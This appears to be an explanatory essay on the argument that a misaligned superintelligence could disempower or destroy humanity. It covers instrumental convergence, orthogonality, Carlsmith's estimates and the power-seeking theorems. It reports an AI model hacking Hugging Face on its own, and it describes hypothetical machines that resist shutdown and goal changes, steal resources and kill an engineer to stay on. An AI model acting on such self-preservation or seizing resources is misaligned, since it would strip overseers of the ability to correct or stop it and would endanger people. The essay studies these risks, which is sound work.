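# Could a superintelligence with its own goals displace humanity? The argument, the physics of resource use, and the objections

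## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Philosophers and computer scientists have long debated whether machines could displace humanity, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now do too. The central argument is that a machine far more intelligent than humans would pursue its own goals and gather power and resources to serve them. This would leave humanity without influence over its own future, or without a planet fit to live on. The machine would displace people because they competed with it for things it could use or were in its way, not because it hated them.

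The argument has parts that rest on philosophy, engineering and physics, so a reader can accept one part and reject another. Anyone can check the physics with a calculator.

### Terms

A *superintelligence* is a machine, or a group of machines, that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all cognitive tasks that matter. This definition is close to one the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2014. An *agent* is a system that chooses actions because it expects them to bring about its goals. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of someone who wants to travel to New York and therefore buys a flight, checks when it leaves and gets up early to pack. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, counts as an agent by Carlsmith's standard, although it models only the game board. A thermostat does not count,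 because it reacts to temperature without planning.

Suppose a traveller is going to New York to see a friend. Seeing the friend is a *final goal*, something the traveller wants for its own sake. Getting a plane ticket is an *instrumental goal*, which matters only because it helps with the visit. Much of the case for worry depends on this distinction, because money, security and influence are useful to almost anyone, whatever their final goals.

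A *misaligned* system has goals that its developers did not intend and would not want. Misalignment differs from ordinary malfunction because a capable misaligned agent might try to stop people from correcting it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not actively resist the clean-up.

People often confuse three bad outcomes. The mildest is *loss of control*, in which people cannot stop or correct some AI system, though this can be local and brief. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The incident was serious, but governments remained as much in charge of the world as before. Whether people can recover from such an episode depends on how much the AI systems already control.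 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told American public radio that he thinks recovery becomes impossible once sufficiently clever AIs have enough control over data centres, factories and weapons (Pfeiffer and Huo, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*).

*Disempowerment*, or loss of influence, means that humanity can no longer steer its own future, whether or not people survive. Chimpanzees are in this position now. Carlsmith points out that they have no say in how the world is run, even though no single person or institution rules it. The quickest route to disempowerment is a *takeover*, in which AI systems seize effectively all power over the world against human wishes. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the transcript of three lectures by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, gives a test for the term.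 After a takeover, anyone who wanted to stop the machines, including the president of the United States, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Carlsmith notes that the machines could also gain power largely peacefully, by selling goods and services that people want.

*Extinction* is a further step. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon after if the survivors could not keep their surroundings habitable. He would regard even a takeover that killed nobody as the end of human self-determination. How many people would die is a separate dispute, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt has offered estimates.

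### Where the idea came from

The worry that machines could displace humans predates the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler observed that machines were developing far faster than animals ever had, and predicted that humans would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He proposed, perhaps not entirely seriously, that every machine be destroyed immediately.

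Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took up the idea in a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He expected that thinking machines, once they existed, would soon surpass human abilities and at some stage take control, much as Butler had imagined. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how machines could come to surpass people so far. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine better than any human at every intellectual task could design a still better one, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

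Later writers disagreed about the proviso. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, recounts that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge built on Good's idea and warned of human extinction if nobody could prevent or confine the explosion. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted the same acceleration but mostly welcomed it. Butler, Turing and Good said little about why a machine would want control. Steve Omohundro and Bostrom offered answers in the 2000s and 2010s, and the modern argument starts from those answers.

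### Six steps

Laid out so that each part can stand or fall separately, the argument goes like this:

1. Goals produce drives. An agent with almost any final goal has reason to keep itself running and to gain power, because both help with the goal. "Drive" is Omohundro's word for such a tendency, and it implies no feeling.
2. More resources nearly always serve a goal. Extra energy, matter and computing power rarely stop being useful, so the agent has little reason to stop acquiring them.
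3. The systems that people build would have such goals. Present methods of making AI would yield agents with lasting aims in the world, and some of those aims would be misaligned.
4. These systems could prevail over humanity if the two came into conflict.
5. They could expand physically on a vast scale, first by multiplying automated industry on Earth and then by capturing much of the Sun's output.
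6. The expansion would leave no room for people, and the machines would not care enough to make room.

The outcome for humanity depends on which steps of the argument hold. If the first four steps hold but machines have no use for vast physical growth, humanity loses power but may well survive. An AI with modest, easily satisfied goals might leave most of the world alone, even if it were very capable. And if developers learn to give their systems the goals they intend, it matters much less who would win a conflict.

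### Carlsmith's version, with numbers

Carlsmith set out the most carefully quantified form of the argument. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion; that make and carry out plans; and that understand, about as well as people do, what gaining power over humans would let them do. Carlsmith estimated the probability that each premise would be true by 2070, assuming the earlier premises were true. The last column gives the running product of these probabilities.

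| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Strong incentives exist to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid unwanted power-seeking are much harder to build than ones that fail to but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
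| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% estimates lower the total most, and Carlsmith gives reasons for both. Developers will watch for power-seeking, and training that selects strongly against it may help a lot. A trillion dollars of damage, equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is also far less severe than the disempowerment of everyone, and smaller failures could lead to recalls, laws and international agreements before larger ones happen. Carlsmith does not rely heavily on this last possibility, because warnings have not solved climate change even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

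In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate premises. The original estimate ranged from roughly 1% with optimistic inputs to 40% with pessimistic ones. A general objection to this method is that multiplying the probabilities of many premises tends to produce a low estimate, because people hesitate to put any single premise near certainty. Carlsmith tried a three-premise version and again got about 5%, but concedes that this is not a very independent check for someone who already has the longer version in mind. A different bias pushes the estimate up, since most of the people with whom Carlsmith discusses the subject are already worried about it.

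Disagreement over the two premises put at 40% affects the estimate more than disagreement over the first premise. Treating the first premise as certain, on the view that the systems in question are arriving, raises the 5% only to about 8%. Raising both 40% figures to 90%, with the others unchanged, raises it to 26%.

### The stronger version

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has worked on the problem since the early 2000s, would raise them at least that far. Its best-known members, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, stated their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding and methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. MIRI also thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could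 prevent the catastrophe.

MIRI and Carlsmith both hold that people can build machines more capable than themselves, that such machines would probably pursue goals, that these goals could differ from those their makers intended, and that the result could be the end of human control. They disagree about how likely this outcome is. MIRI considers wrong goals very likely and a superintelligence with wrong goals lethal, whereas Carlsmith sees a considerable chance that developers will get the goals right or that society will correct its mistakes in time. MIRI also expects human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence, while Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on a rapid escalation or a single dominant machine.

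None of Carlsmith's six premises involves vast physical expansion or a shortage of room for people. Carlsmith remarks that an AI need not want the atoms in human bodies; it might harm people only because they threatened its plans or competed with it for resources. The claims about expansion therefore matter little to whether humanity would lose power but a great deal to whether it would survive. MIRI expects extinction, so it needs these claims or some other reason to think humanity would not survive.

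### How seriously people take it in late 2026

On 9 November 2026, in the first of that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Christiano said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The warning drew notice partly because Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback that made modern chatbots possible, led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says Christiano has long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

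Christiano said in Toronto that the chance of a takeover would be about even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He expects more caution than that and hopes the true figure is much lower, and he stressed that no such number comes from a quantitative model. In September he had put the chance of catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

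Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, wrote in September 2026 that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. This is an estimate of extinction, a different outcome from the one Christiano estimated, and it covers a longer period, so averaging the two would be misleading. Hubinger considers current models low-risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* explains that the worry is *recursive self-improvement*, in which companies hand the development of AI over to AI and progress becomes too fast for people to oversee. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% a not unreasonable estimate of the risk of extinction.

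The computer scientist Wendy Hall suggested that some of this messaging could be "PR and marketing" ahead of the companies' stock-market listings, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. The companies do have a commercial motive, but it doesn't explain this episode well. Hubinger's post was a reply to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned over the danger. It also said that Anthropic has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, which is unlikely to reassure investors.

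The sharpest recent change in forecasts of timing comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

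These dates change a lot. Less than a year earlier, the same group had pointed to 2034 for superintelligence, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. In August 2026, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of the speed-up that METR's figures implied three months later below 4%. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in that year as the baseline.

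### Can anyone build it?

All six steps assume that somebody builds a superintelligence, which the computer scientist and author Cal Newport does not expect. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argues that nobody knows how to make such a machine or whether one is possible, that many key innovations are missing, and that enlarging language models, the technology behind chatbots, will not supply them. He regards recursive self-improvement as a trope from the 1960s that lets people avoid discussing technical details. He expects more immediate dangers, namely reckless experiments and "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

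Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible seems the weakest objection to the argument. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull, and uses neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster, and a computer can fill a warehouse. It would be strange if evolution, under those constraints, had reached the limit of what any mind can do. MIRI notes that within a year Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest, with no pause at the human level. This is a small precedent, because Go is a closed game with clear rules, and the same leap in every field at once is a much larger claim.

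Newport has a stronger case when he says that nobody has a blueprint. But AI companies have not needed one so far; they train larger systems and find out afterwards what those systems can do. Recent results make it hard to argue that the technology has stalled. Christiano reported that, on a test made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours, AI went from completing under 2% acceptably to about 40% in one year. Christiano also judged that a burst of AI-driven advances in mathematics in October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). And self-improvement is no longer only a trope, since METR has estimated how much AI already speeds up AI development.

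That figure rests on private company data, and faster research is not the same as superintelligence. Christiano grants that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power. He puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about two in three, with low confidence, leaving about one in three for something closer to what Newport expects. Newport may be right about the next few years. But his unqualified claim that OpenAI and Anthropic can't build superintelligence went well beyond what anyone knew in September 2026, and the months since have made it harder to defend.

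The danger may also arise before AI reaches full superintelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that an AI could become very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, even if it didn't match all of them. Carlsmith used the same threshold. A group of systems would meet it if they beat the best people at hacking, persuasion and engineering, and understood what they would gain from power over humans, even if they remained worse than people at many other things.

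## Why almost any goal is said to produce the same drives

The first step of the argument, from goals to drives, comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he set out to show that a machine with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully. He identified several drives that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". His main example was a machine with the goal of playing chess, which seems harmless.

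Each drive follows from a short practical argument. For self-protection, Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) argues that a system whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play chess once someone has turned it off. Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew followed this easily, though some adults in his audiences stood up and shouted at him.

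### The chess machine, drive by drive

Suppose a machine's only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It can plan ahead, knows that it is a program running on a computer, and can act outside the game, for instance over the internet.

*Self-improvement.* Most actions help with one game, but a better search algorithm helps with every later game. The machine makes the improvement once and benefits for as long as it runs. Self-modification is also risky, because a change that accidentally altered the goal would affect every later game too. The machine therefore has reason to study its own workings closely before it changes them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation of the paper, Omohundro doubts that designers could simply forbid self-improvement. A machine that cannot edit its own code might get around the ban by writing a second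 program to do the work.

*Clarifying goals.* Designers may leave a machine's goal implicit in its code. If the machine expects its later versions to rewrite that code, it has reason to state the goal explicitly, so that they still serve it. Goals can also conflict. A machine that should play both chess and checkers has to decide how many games of one are worth a game of the other. A *utility function* sets such trade-offs by giving every possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The machine then picks the action with the highest *expected utility*, the average of those numbers weighted by how probable each outcome is given that action.

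Omohundro expects a utility function, rather than a looser set of preferences, because of a theorem that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. An agent whose choices fit no utility function can lose resources and get nothing in return. In Omohundro's example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis keeps paying to travel and never ends up better off. Rivals have an incentive to find and exploit such loops. Markets and evolution correct only weaknesses that competitors already exploit, but a machine that inspects its own design could look for every weakness, including those no one exploits yet.

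*Protecting the utility function.* If someone proposes to make the chess machine play checkers too, it evaluates the proposal with its current utility function, which counts only chess wins. Playing checkers would mean fewer chess wins, so the machine has reason to resist. Omohundro allows a few exceptions. A machine might change its utility function if its goal refers to the function itself, or if the function takes up so much storage that deleting rarely used parts is worthwhile. It might also add revenge to its goals and let its rivals see the change, because a believable threat deters attack. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a beaten system may accept new goals that preserve some of its old ones if the alternative is destruction.

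Self-protection is one of these drives. Suppose the machine expects to win 1,000 games a year for ten years. A 1% chance that someone will unplug it tomorrow reduces its expected total by 100 wins, so a precaution that removes the risk is worth taking if it reduces the total by less than that. Many of the precautions Omohundro lists are ordinary, such as backups in several places and defences against hackers. But the machine's utility function gives no weight to the life of an engineer who keeps trying to unplug it, and Omohundro concludes that the machine would kill if it had to.

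*Acquiring resources.* More computing power lets the machine search more deeply, and money buys chess books and lessons. Stealing computing time serves the goal as well as buying it, so Omohundro expects the machine to break into computers and rob banks. Almost any goal can use space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), so these are the most general resources.

*Using resources efficiently.* The machine also has reason to play the best chess it can with the resources it already has. Omohundro's rule is that an extra unit of a resource should add the same expected utility wherever the machine puts it. If another gigabyte of memory for openings would bring three more wins a year, and another gigabyte for endgames only one, the machine should move memory from endgames to openings until the two gains are equal. In calculus notation, ∂U/∂r is the same for every part of the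 machine, where U is expected utility and r is the amount of the resource that part receives.

Some goals don't produce these drives. For example, a machine whose only goal is to turn itself off has no reason to protect itself. Omohundro calls such goals "perverse" and thinks they matter little for real systems.

### Bostrom's refinement

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, and worded it more carefully. An instrumental value is convergent if achieving it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values.

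That inference can be disputed even if the definition is sound. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that what helps an agent achieve one of its goals need not help it achieve all of them together. For example, working longer hours may pay for a holiday but ruin a marriage. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that agents could seek power, as most people sometimes do, without seeking it to a catastrophic degree.

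Bostrom lists five convergent values and is frank about their limits.

| Instrumental value | When an agent may have little reason to pursue it |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Its goal does not extend into the future, or an exact copy will carry the goal on |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping its final goals unchanged) | Others will deal with it only if it changes its goals; it has a final goal of becoming, say, more compassionate; or part of its goal costs more to store than it is worth |
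| Cognitive enhancement (better reasoning and more knowledge) | Learning costs more than it brings, reliable advice is at hand, or the agent's goals include not knowing something |
| Technological perfection | The technology costs more than it is worth, conflicts with a final goal or threatens the agent's own stability |
| Resource acquisition | It lacks the technology to gather resources cheaply, or equally powerful rivals already hold them |

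Cognitive enhancement is not always useful, as the sea squirt illustrates. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom is also less sure than Omohundro that agents will remove every inconsistency. An agent that never expects anyone to exploit its slightly incoherent beliefs through bets loses little by keeping them, and saves the effort of correcting them.

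Bostrom thinks keeping its goal may matter more to a software agent than keeping its body. A chess machine with a thousand exact copies has little reason to resist the deletion of one copy, but a strong reason to resist a change to the goal in all of them. An engineer who found that such a machine did not resist being switched off would therefore learn little about whether it would resist retraining.

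A machine's drives therefore depend on its circumstances as well as its goal. Bostrom's strongest claims are about a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He concedes that if there are rivals, or even if there might be, its reasons for acting become more complicated in ways nobody yet fully understands. The thesis also predicts only what a superintelligence would try to get, not how, since it might use methods no human has thought of.

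### Paperclips and the orthogonality thesis

These drives alone do not make a machine dangerous to people. A superintelligence whose final goal was human welfare would also have reason to protect itself and gather resources, but it would use them for people's benefit. The argument therefore also needs a reason to think that a very intelligent machine could have a different goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats this possibility as a separate premise.

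Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal". "Orthogonal" means at right angles. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, almost every point describes a possible agent. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

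The standard illustration is the *paperclip maximiser*, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. It might cooperate with people for years because it needs their factories and power stations, and they might find it very helpful. It would stop cooperating once it could make more paperclips without them. Bostrom describes a similar change in a machine that calculates the digits of pi. It behaves well when good behaviour yields more digits, but its conduct would change instantly if it expected to calculate more by destroying humanity. The examples separate skill at reaching a goal from good sense about which goals are worth reaching, which usually come together in people we call wise. They do not assume that a company will build either machine.

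The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible, so it doesn't show that misaligned goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about AI defend this modest claim but then rely on a stronger one, and so overstate the chance of a hostile machine. This criticism is fair, and Bostrom himself notes that a combination of intelligence and goal may be logically possible but hard to build. If misaligned goals are likely, the reason must lie in how companies make AI.

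### Which machines the argument covers

Omohundro's phrase "of any design" is too broad if it covers every chess program. Existing chess programs play far better than any human, and none has tried to acquire resources outside the game. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, explains that programmers define a chess program's goal relative to a *search space*, the set of moves and positions that the program can consider. The goal has no meaning outside that space, so more computing power leads the program to better moves but never to a plan to seize a power station. The post anticipates the reply that designers could widen the search space to include the world, and dismisses it as begging the question. It would be no surprise, for example, if a military drone that could already identify and kill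 people killed its opponent after someone taught it chess.

The objection is right about ordinary chess programs, but the drone example implies that a system with a wide enough range of actions would find the strategies Omohundro describes. His talk likewise requires that the system have some ability to model the future effects of its actions and reason about them. On this reading, "any design" means that the internal machinery can be neural networks or hand-written rules, but the system must still plan about the world and about itself. Developers now build AI agents that write software and operate computers, and the model that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 clearly had a wider range of actions than a chess program. Designers can still choose a narrow search space, but doing so removes much of what makes such agents useful.

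*AI prediction case study 5*, by Armstrong and two colleagues, separates a weak claim, that an AI could end up with these drives, from a strong claim, that it very likely would. The distinction matters even for machines with a wide view. Armstrong considers the weak claim almost certainly true, because each change makes the machine better at what its programmers asked for. The strong claim needs further assumptions, and human behavior is evidence against it. People have goals, yet many of them turn down powerful careers, damage their brains with alcohol or avoid learning on principle. The Puritan minister John Cotton, for example, warned that the more learned people were, the more fit they would be to serve Satan.

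A commenter on the analysis answered that people who give up a clear head for pleasure are trading something useful for something they want, much as people spend their savings on trips to Tahiti. Those trips don't show that money is useless. This answers the objection about drinkers, but it is a weaker answer to the objection that many people could easily have more power and don't want it.

Armstrong also doubts that a machine would turn itself into a strict maximiser of expected utility. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, by the philosopher Adam Bales, examines the argument that it would. According to this argument, only agents that maximise expected utility are safe from a series of trades that guarantees a loss, and sophisticated systems would probably avoid such losses. Armstrong replies that people aren't safe from such trades either, but in practice they lose a little on extended warranties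 and seldom much more. A strict maximiser would also sacrifice anything its utility function left out, so a machine that did not fully understand its own values might reasonably decline to become one. The pressure to become one is strongest where ruthless competitors are looking for weaknesses to exploit.

These doubts weaken the step about utility functions more than the rest of the argument. A machine with muddled preferences that has the goal of winning next month's chess tournament still has a reason to be running then. The muddle affects how far the machine would go, since a strict maximiser would sacrifice any amount of what it doesn't value, while a machine with many half-settled aims might not. Armstrong suggests treating Omohundro's account as economists treat supply and demand curves, as a simplified model that helps even where real cases depart from it. Omohundro called for a rigorous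 science of such systems, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares made an early attempt at the mathematics in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*.

### Would a superintelligence see that its goal is pointless?

Many people find the paperclip maximiser absurd because they think anything clever enough to take over the world would surely be clever enough to notice that paperclips are not worth it. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) argues against this view but states the case for it fairly. The case is that smarter people tend to be better at reasoning and learning, which should include moral reasoning. As some historical support, Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany.

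The mathematician Olle Häggström explains why a machine that reflects on its goal might keep it. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021), a paperclip maximiser considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It judges both goals by how many paperclips would result. Switching would almost always produce fewer, so it keeps its goal. It might switch under threat. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the machine converts to ecosystem preservation, and to destroy every paperclip it finds if the machine refuses. The machine would then change its goal for the sake of paperclips.

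The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not recognise a worthier goal than making paperclips and pursue it instead. Häggström answered that a machine which did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until something better came along. He admits that this is somewhat circular, because it presupposes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal.

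That presupposition could fail if morality is objective, but Häggström lists three conditions that would all have to hold. Objective moral truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and knowing them must compel the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Bostrom adds that by intelligence his thesis means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a person who plans carefully for the future but does not care about any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. Such a person may be irrational but could still be a brilliant planner. Similarly, a machine might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty lets a mind grasp moral truths. Even if all three conditions held, people might not be safe, because the true morality might favour filling the universe with the most efficient possible pleasure,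 and human brains do not produce pleasure that efficiently.

Müller and Cannon (2021) make the objection more precise in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They argue that the case for danger uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that escapes human control needs *general intelligence*, the broad kind that people have, but more of it. The orthogonality thesis, they say, is plausible only for *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to reach a given goal. To become dangerous, a chess program has to think about things outside the game, such as electricity, money and its opponent's psychology. They argue that a mind capable of this should also be able to ask whether chess is worth playing, just as an adult playing against a small child may decide that winning isn't the point.

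Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo. People who believe in the danger expect it to realise that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to expect the first two realisations and not the third.

Häggström replies that the machine can consider all these thoughts without accepting them all. A more intelligent mind is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. For this machine, "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", so it is also false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when the number of wins is the same. The line is therefore less arbitrary than it looks. The goal gives the machine a reason to think about its power supply, which affects how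 many games it wins, but no reason to replace the goal.

This reply works only for a machine with a single, clear final goal. Häggström suggests that people revise their aims partly because they are unclear about their final goals. An AI that had picked up many loosely held aims in training might be similar, and reflection could then change its goals for better or worse. Müller and Cannon show that the argument depends on a simplified account of goals that may not fit real machines, though they do not show that a superintelligence would reason its way to decency.

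### "Drive" and the charge of anthropomorphism

A chess machine can have a reason to stay switched on without fearing death. It needs only a goal and a correct prediction that being switched off would keep it from achieving that goal. A common complaint is that this argument reads human psychology into machines, and Omohundro's wording makes that reading easy. The word "drive" suggests hunger or lust, and he compares the chess machine to a paranoid human sociopath. Bostrom avoids the term because it suggests an urge that willpower might sometimes resist. He observes that nobody would say people have a "drive" to fill in their tax returns, although most have good instrumental reasons to do so. The chess machine's reason to stay on is instrumental in the same sense. Omohundro applies the same logic to companies and committees, which have no feelings of their own.

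The charge also applies to anyone who assumes that a machine would grow kind or modest as it grew intelligent, because they are expecting a human pattern of development from something that is not human. Bostrom asks readers to picture all possible minds as a vast space. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours in it because their brains are nearly identical in design, but a machine could lie far from both.

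Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the complaint a firmer basis in biology. Living things have to rebuild themselves constantly or die, and natural selection has given them internal urges that serve survival. Language models produce outputs for others and take their goals from users' prompts, so Heylighen concludes that they have no motive of their own to survive or dominate. This is a good reason to doubt that a language model values survival for its own sake, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on that. If a user gives an agent the goal of winning a month-long chess tournament, the agent needs to keep running for a month to reach it.

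Heylighen also argues that no physical computer could work out a realistic utility function, because the possible outcomes multiply too fast, and that this rules out instrumental convergence. But no computer can examine every possible chess game either, and programs that examine a tiny fraction of them beat every human player. This suggests that rough estimates of what helps are enough for a system to prefer it.

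Heylighen's more serious point is that intelligence and values may not be as orthogonal in language models as Bostrom's graph suggests. These models absorb human values along with human knowledge from the writing they learn from, and those values help them tell what is relevant in a situation. The paperclip maximiser does not describe such systems well. But human writing records cruelty and ambition as well as kindness, and a system can predict what a good person would say without being guided by it. Heylighen himself thinks the real challenge is to make sure that language models apply the ethical values they have learned.

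## What the mathematical results on power-seeking prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that almost any goal gives an agent reason to survive and gather resources. Since the mid-2010s, computer scientists and philosophers have tried to turn parts of that argument into theorems. A proof needs exact definitions of "power" and "almost any goal", and the results depend heavily on the definitions each researcher chooses.

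### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. The model lists the *states* the agent can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A *reward function* represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to every state. The agent collects the reward of each state it visits, and a *discount rate* γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% as much as one now, and a reward two steps away for 81%. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest discounted total.

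Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state *s*, they take a random mix of reward functions, work out how well an optimal agent starting in *s* would do under each, and average the results:

POWER(*s*, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V(*s*, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can earn from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward of *s* itself, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't affect. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

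Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one such number, 1/2. An agent that can settle at once in whichever of two states it prefers gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, the average is 9/10. Each added option increases the agent's power, but by less than the one before.

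There are infinitely many reward functions, so a claim about "most" of them needs some way of counting. Turner and colleagues take any one reward function and assign its values to the states in every possible order. Suppose an agent can reach four end states equally easily and will stay in whichever it enters, and one of the four is shutdown. If the rewards are 10, 5, 2 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign them, and shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, so it is best in one case in four. With 100 end states, it would be best in one case in 100.

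The theorem extends this to more complicated environments. Suppose an agent can go left or right and has no other way of reaching either side, and the right contains a copy of everything on the left plus something more. For any reward function that makes left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes right better. Because the arrangements of rewards pair up in this way, left can't be better in more than half of them. Turner and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, the action that keeps more options open tends both to be optimal and to lead to more power, whatever the discount rate.

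Exact copies are rare, so a second theorem covers agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. Such an agent eventually settles into one state or a cycle of states. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, and under most shuffled rewards the agent does better by settling somewhere else. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a live player can still reach thousands of states or cycles in which to settle. Avoiding the ghost is therefore better under most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

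Moving to a more powerful state isn't always the best choice for most goals, so the result doesn't follow simply from defining power as the ability to get what one wants. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, one path leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second path is optimal twice as often. For most goals the more powerful state is a detour, much as a big railway hub is a detour for someone who could take a direct train.

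The theorems cover optimal agents in finite worlds that they can observe completely. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise concludes that the work does not establish that systems trained in practice must seek power, but does show that power-seeking can be the best course for an agent that does not value power itself.

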